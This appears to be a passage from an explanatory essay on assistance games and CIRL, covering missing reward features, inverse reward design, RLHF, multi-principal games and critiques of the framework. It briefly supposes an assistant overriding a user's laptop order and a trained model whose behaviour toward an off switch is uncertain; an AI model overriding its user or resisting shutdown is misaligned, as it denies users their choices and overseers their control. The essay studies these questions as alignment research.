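An assistance game needs a set of possible rewards and a probability for each. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that many failures come from features missing from that set. Facebook, for example, could measure how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it. A company may take a long time to discover that a feature is missing, and longer to find a way to measure it.

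An assistant that is certain which features matter to a user can disobey the first order it receives if its list leaves one out. Suppose an assistant that buys laptops assumes that only price and speed matter. The user orders a silent laptop for £1,100 instead of a faster, noisier one for £900. The £900 laptop is better on both price and speed, so however the assistant weighs them, it can only conclude that the user has made a mistake. If it expects people to make mistakes, it may buy her the £900 laptop instead.

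Hadfield-Menell and Milli found this effect in simulations of a repeated game where a person orders one of ten actions and the assistant may choose a different one. When the researchers hid features from the assistant, it could become confidently wrong and never recover. Irrelevant features did much less harm, because the assistant eventually learned to ignore them. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few, although people then have to provide more information before the assistant becomes useful.

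In 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and others tried to make an assistant allow for what its designer had overlooked. Their method, inverse reward design, treats a written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. For example, a designer might test a robot in a park with dirt paths, grass and pots of gold, and adjust its reward function until the robot fetches the gold and mostly keeps to the paths. The robot then goes to Hawaii, where it encounters lava. The park had no lava, so the value the designer assigned to lava could not have affected the robot's behavior there. The robot should therefore treat that value as unknown.

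Uncertainty alone does not make the robot avoid the lava. If it maximises average reward, it may walk straight across, because for all it knows lava is as likely to be good as bad. Hadfield-Menell therefore made the robot cautious, so that it judged each plan by the reward functions that scored it worst. This failed at first because the worst-case scores depended mostly on arbitrary constants. Adding 100 to the value of every outcome does not change what a person chooses, so the robot cannot learn from her choices whether a reward function includes such a constant. To fix this, the designer has to choose an outcome that all the candidate reward functions score equally. That choice determines what the robot falls back on when it is unsure, and the robot must still be able to tell lava from dirt.

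RLHF avoids part of this problem because raters can react to things that nobody listed. A rater can mark down a condescending reply even if no designer thought of tone. Pretraining helps as well. On TalkRL, Shah said that he could not write a program to recognise irony, but that a model trained on internet text might learn the concept, and designers could then use it in a reward.

Assistance games can draw on the same concepts, and Laidlaw and colleagues' outline for language models does so by writing θ in ordinary language. The difficulty of listing rewards is therefore a better explanation for their limited influence on training before large language models than since. The difficulty remains, though, because a written description of a task can omit the noise of a laptop as easily as a list of features can.

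### Good guesses without an explicit belief

Pretraining also reduced how much an assistant has to find out from its user. If someone asks for a birthday message to a colleague, a language model can guess the length and tone from the many messages in its training data. In effect, it has learned something like the prior that the designer of an assistance game would have had to write. If the guess is wrong, the user can say so and get another message. The calculation about *Miracle on 34th Street* showed that when a correction is no more trouble than a question, the assistant should answer without asking first. Many requests to chatbots are like this, so products could succeed without an explicit model of their users.

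On longer tasks, language-model agents tend to commit too soon. Ma and colleagues trace this to a failure to track uncertainty about what the user wants, which is the problem assistance games address. The explanation above therefore holds for a chatbot that drafts messages but is much weaker for an agent that can delete files.

Safety researchers were also cautious because training changes a model's parameters until it behaves well in the training games, but does not determine how the model arrives at that behaviour. One model might weigh the evidence about its user, while another might ask a question whenever a request is short. If both score equally well in training, the developer may not know which kind of model they have until it meets an unfamiliar situation, such as a user reaching for the off switch. The off-switch theorem applies only to an assistant that has the right kind of belief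 and acts on it, so training a model in an assistance game could make it more helpful without providing the guarantee that had interested safety researchers.

This is a good reason for them to have worked on other things, but it does not explain why companies preferred RLHF, which also lacks such a guarantee.

### When several people want different things

CIRL has one human, while a product has many users and can affect people who never use it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) gives each of several people their own reward function. The designer chooses a rule for combining the rewards, such as adding them up or counting only the reward of the person who does worst. The people first demonstrate what they want, and the assistant then acts for the whole group.

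Even honest demonstrations can leave out what the assistant needs to know. Suppose the assistant chooses a weekly film for two flatmates, whose enjoyment of each kind of film is as follows:

| | Action | Romance | Comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

When Anna chooses for herself, she always watches action films, and Ben always watches romances, so the assistant never learns that both like comedies nearly as much. If it settles on either favourite, the flatmates lose 0.35 every week compared with a comedy. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, in general, an assistant that watches people who never make mistakes and then commits to one option loses nothing with one person, but with several its losses can grow for as long as it keeps acting.

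People may also have a reason to mislead the assistant. Suppose it sets the heating to the average of the temperatures the flatmates choose when home alone. Anna likes 18 degrees and Ben likes 21. If Ben turns the dial to 24, the average is 21. Fickinger and colleagues simulated the same tactic on a small grid, where an assistant pooled the paths of two people and used IRL to infer a single reward function. One simulated person planned her path to pull the combined data towards what she wanted. She did best by walking the path she actually preferred when the other person had similar preferences, but did better with a misleading path when their preferences had nothing in common.

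The designer cannot, in general, remove this incentive by choosing a better rule. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 to demonstrations by people who care much more about what the assistant will do later than about the demonstration itself. The designer would like each person to have one demonstration that is best for them whatever the others do. A rule that involves no chance can achieve this only if it allows just two possible outcomes or lets one person decide. The theorem does not apply to some narrower problems. If three people each want the room as close as possible to their favourite temperature, setting the heating to the middle one of their three choices gives nobody a reason to exaggerate.

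Misleading the assistant becomes less attractive when the person loses something by doing it. Suppose an assistant will order a shared lunch for five colleagues, choosing the dish they have picked most often for themselves. Two always pick pizza and two always pick curry. The fifth values sushi at 0.5, curry at 0.4 and pizza at 0.1. Picking sushi leaves pizza and curry tied, so a coin toss decides and the shared lunch is worth 0.25 to her on average. If she picks curry instead, curry wins and the shared lunch is worth 0.4 to her. The table gives her total value for all the meals.

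| Her own lunches | Shared lunches | If she always picks sushi | If she always picks curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 20 | 5.50 | 8.40 |

If she has two lunches of her own to eat first, she does better to be honest. Fickinger and colleagues prove that under this kind of vote, people do best by being honest if they give enough demonstrations before one group decision and each person's favourite is better than the alternatives by some minimum margin. A deployed assistant is closer to the last row, because someone can rate a reply in a second and the rating may influence many later replies.

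Even so, conflict between people does not explain well why RLHF succeeded, because RLHF also pools the judgements of people who disagree and could also receive misleading ones. A company can largely avoid the problem within a single conversation by treating it as a game with one user and protecting everyone else with separate rules. The multi-principal results are a bigger problem for the broader aim of *Human Compatible*, which is to make AI beneficial to people in general. Russell acknowledges this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where the open questions include how to handle the preferences of evil people and how to compare different people's preferences. Hadfield-Menell warned on AXRP that a system that perfectly serves one person or company could give them even more power over everyone else.

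### A way to state the problem

Perhaps developers did not adopt assistance games because the framework was never a training method. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that it is "first and foremost" a tool for analysis, which helps researchers state their assumptions and work out what follows. It identifies targets but not how to reach them. Designing a current system as the solution to an assistance game would not, on its own, meaningfully reduce existential risk, because no existing inference method could track the kind of uncertainty that a dangerously capable system would need. Hadfield-Menell did expect designing current systems this way to have other, more immediate benefits, and thought the theory showed that researchers should invest heavily in estimating uncertainty about what people want.

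Hadfield-Menell's advice to people who train neural networks was similarly general. He advised them to remember that labels and rewards are incomplete attempts to describe what somebody wants, and to look for behaviour that their measurements miss, find a way to measure it, and feed the result back into the system. A developer could do all of this while using RLHF. If the framework influenced practice in this way, the influence would be very hard to detect, because the training method would still be called RLHF.

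Other proponents have wanted more from the method. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell presents the three principles as a new foundation for building AI and hopes for standard designs that regulators could refer to. He adds that researchers must first complete the theory and the algorithms, then turn them into useful products such as digital assistants or household robots. Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing RLHF. Hadfield-Menell was speaking five years after the CIRL paper, when nobody had yet made the method work on a large problem, so hindsight may partly explain the modest description.

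Critics think the framework leaves out too much even as a statement of the problem. *Is CIRL a promising agenda* quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who considers an update rule that leads to a good goal "just a reframing of the problem of specifying a desirable goal". One contributor explains the objection by saying that the hard part is correctly inferring what a person wants from observations of her, and that CIRL provides little guidance on how to do that. Another agrees that nobody has a satisfactory account of how preferences relate to behaviour, but regards CIRL as a first step in a good direction.

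Ngo is right that the framework does not supply the prior or the human model. A developer needs both to train a system, but people can debate much of the framework without them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated their assumptions precisely enough for others to change one at a time, which let Neth show how a small chance of misleading answers undermines deference and Carey show what a sign error does. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that much of the off-switch game's power comes from being simple enough to explain to friends with no technical background. It is that simple because it takes the assistant's belief as given, and a developer would have to build that belief.
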